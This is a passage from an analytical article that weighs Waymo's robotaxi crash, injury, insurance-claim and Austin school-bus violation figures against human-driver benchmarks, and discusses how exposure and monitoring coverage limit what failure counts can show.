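The test for whether a crash was reportable relies on judgement, but Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if about 203 of the 372 crashes were reportable, or 55% instead of 17%. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model apply similar written criteria to a comparable set of crashes from several companies. The model classed 26.8% as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with IIHS's 21.6%. If Waymo's count of reportable crashes rose in the same proportion, its rate would still be 61% below the human rate.

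Smaller groups of crashes support much weaker conclusions. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but this was based on only two crashes, so the true rate could have been anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo more recently reported 84% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark over 21 million miles in Austin.

Across all its cities up to June 2026, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. The human figure includes a correction for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without the correction, it would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. To erase even this smaller difference, Waymo would have to have left out about three quarters of its own injury crashes. That is hard to believe, because its fleet records its driving continuously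 and the company has a legal duty to report crashes.

Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had, or about 3 instead of 58. It leaves a crash out of this count if it cannot get the police report in time. Three such crashes would lower the reduction to 90%, which is still large, but the exact percentage is less certain than it looks.

Empty cars make injuries harder to compare, because nobody inside can get hurt. In Jang's data, 28% of the driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of the human ones. The share was 44% for driverless cars with people inside, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its figures include people outside the car and that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in it. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were 82% less common, so empty cars can't explain most of the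 reduction.

Quartz (2026) reports another objection, that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. IIHS and Waymo both leave freeways out of their figures for human drivers, and Waymo also weights its figures toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Neither adjusts fully for weather or time of day. The human figures also include drunk and distracted drivers, so they reflect average drivers rather than careful ones.

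Insurance claims provide another check on failure rates, with different gaps in coverage. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims against Waymo than against human drivers. People whose cars are damaged have as much reason to claim against Waymo as against a human driver, and probably more, so missing claims are unlikely to explain the result. The reinsurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, but IIHS independently reached a similar conclusion from crash reports.

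Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet's own rate counts its crashed vehicles, so the proper benchmark is 3.3. Comparing it with 1.9 instead makes the fleet look about 74% worse.

None of these studies measures how often driverless cars fail without crashing. A fleet can have a very low crash rate and still pass school buses illegally every week.

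### Ten thousand school bus violations

Austin's bus cameras film both human-driven and driverless cars, so coverage should be similar for both, unlike in crash data. But the camera data lacks the exposure figures that are available for crash data.

Before the cameras arrived, drivers in Austin committed 10,000 to 12,000 school bus violations a year, according to School Transportation News. By January 2026, the district had recorded more than 7,000 for the school year, including 24 by Waymo's cars. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo says it is confident it does better than human drivers around school buses. Its safety chief mentions thousands of safe encounters a week across the country and the more than 10,000 human violations a year in Austin.

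Those figures don't support the claim, because they don't include how often human drivers met a stopped school bus. Waymo's 24 violations were about 0.34% of the 7,000. Its cars did better than average only if they made up more than 0.34% of the vehicles that met a stopped school bus.

Mileage gives a rough idea of that share. Waymo drove 17.8 million miles in Austin in the year to June 2026, which would be 0.34% of the city's driving if the total were 5.2 billion miles. Austin has about a million people, and Americans drive roughly 9,600 miles each a year, which suggests a total of 9.6 billion miles. Some of those miles are on freeways, where school buses don't stop for children. If freeways account for 40% of the miles, Waymo did slightly worse than average, and if they account for half, it did slightly better. Waymo's fleet was also smaller in the autumn, when most of the violations occurred,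 which would make its violation rate for that period higher. The estimate is far too rough to show whether Waymo did better or worse than human drivers, but it gives no reason to assume that Waymo did much better.

The district's own comparison has a similar weakness because it treats Waymo's whole fleet as one owner, while an individual driver meets few school buses. According to FOX 7 Austin, 98% of those who received a citation had no second violation, while Waymo had two dozen violations. If 7,000 citations fell at random on half a million drivers, about 98.6% of those cited would not receive another in the same period, even if citations did not change how anyone drove.

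Nationally, drivers illegally pass school buses an estimated 42 million times a year, according to a survey that Education Week (2026) cites. Calculating a failure rate from that estimate also requires knowing how often drivers encounter a stopped school bus. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, five human drivers passed the same bus as the Waymo car, but the NTSB doesn't say how many others waited.

An answer to NHTSA's request would also give the number of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars had encountered. To compare those cars fairly with human drivers, the district would then need to count the drivers who stopped, which it could do by reviewing all the bus camera footage from a sample of stops. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board reviewed how often people pass school buses, so the company may already have its own estimate, but the recall report doesn't give the figure.

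### Which conclusions survive?

The table below compares four cases for a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week, with either 4 failures a week (a high rate) or 0.4 (a low rate), and monitoring coverage of either 90% or 10%. With the high rate and 10% coverage, the fleet records 0.4 failures a week. With the low rate and 90% coverage, it records 0.36. An outsider with only the count could not tell these two cases apart, although failures are ten times as frequent in one as in the other. In all four cases, a doubled count is evidence of worse software only if exposure and coverage have stayed the same.

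| Conclusion | High rate, 90% coverage | High rate, 10% coverage | Low rate, 90% coverage | Low rate, 10% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One confirmed record means that the failure can happen | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| The first recorded failure was probably the first | Holds | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Few records mean few failures | Doesn't apply, as there are many records | Fails | Holds | True here, but the records can't establish it |
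| Thirteen quiet weeks after a fix mean that the rate has fallen | Holds | Holds, if coverage is steady | Holds | Fails, as silence is likely anyway |
| Quiet weeks needed to conclude that a fix has at least halved the rate | 2 | 15 | 17 | 150 |
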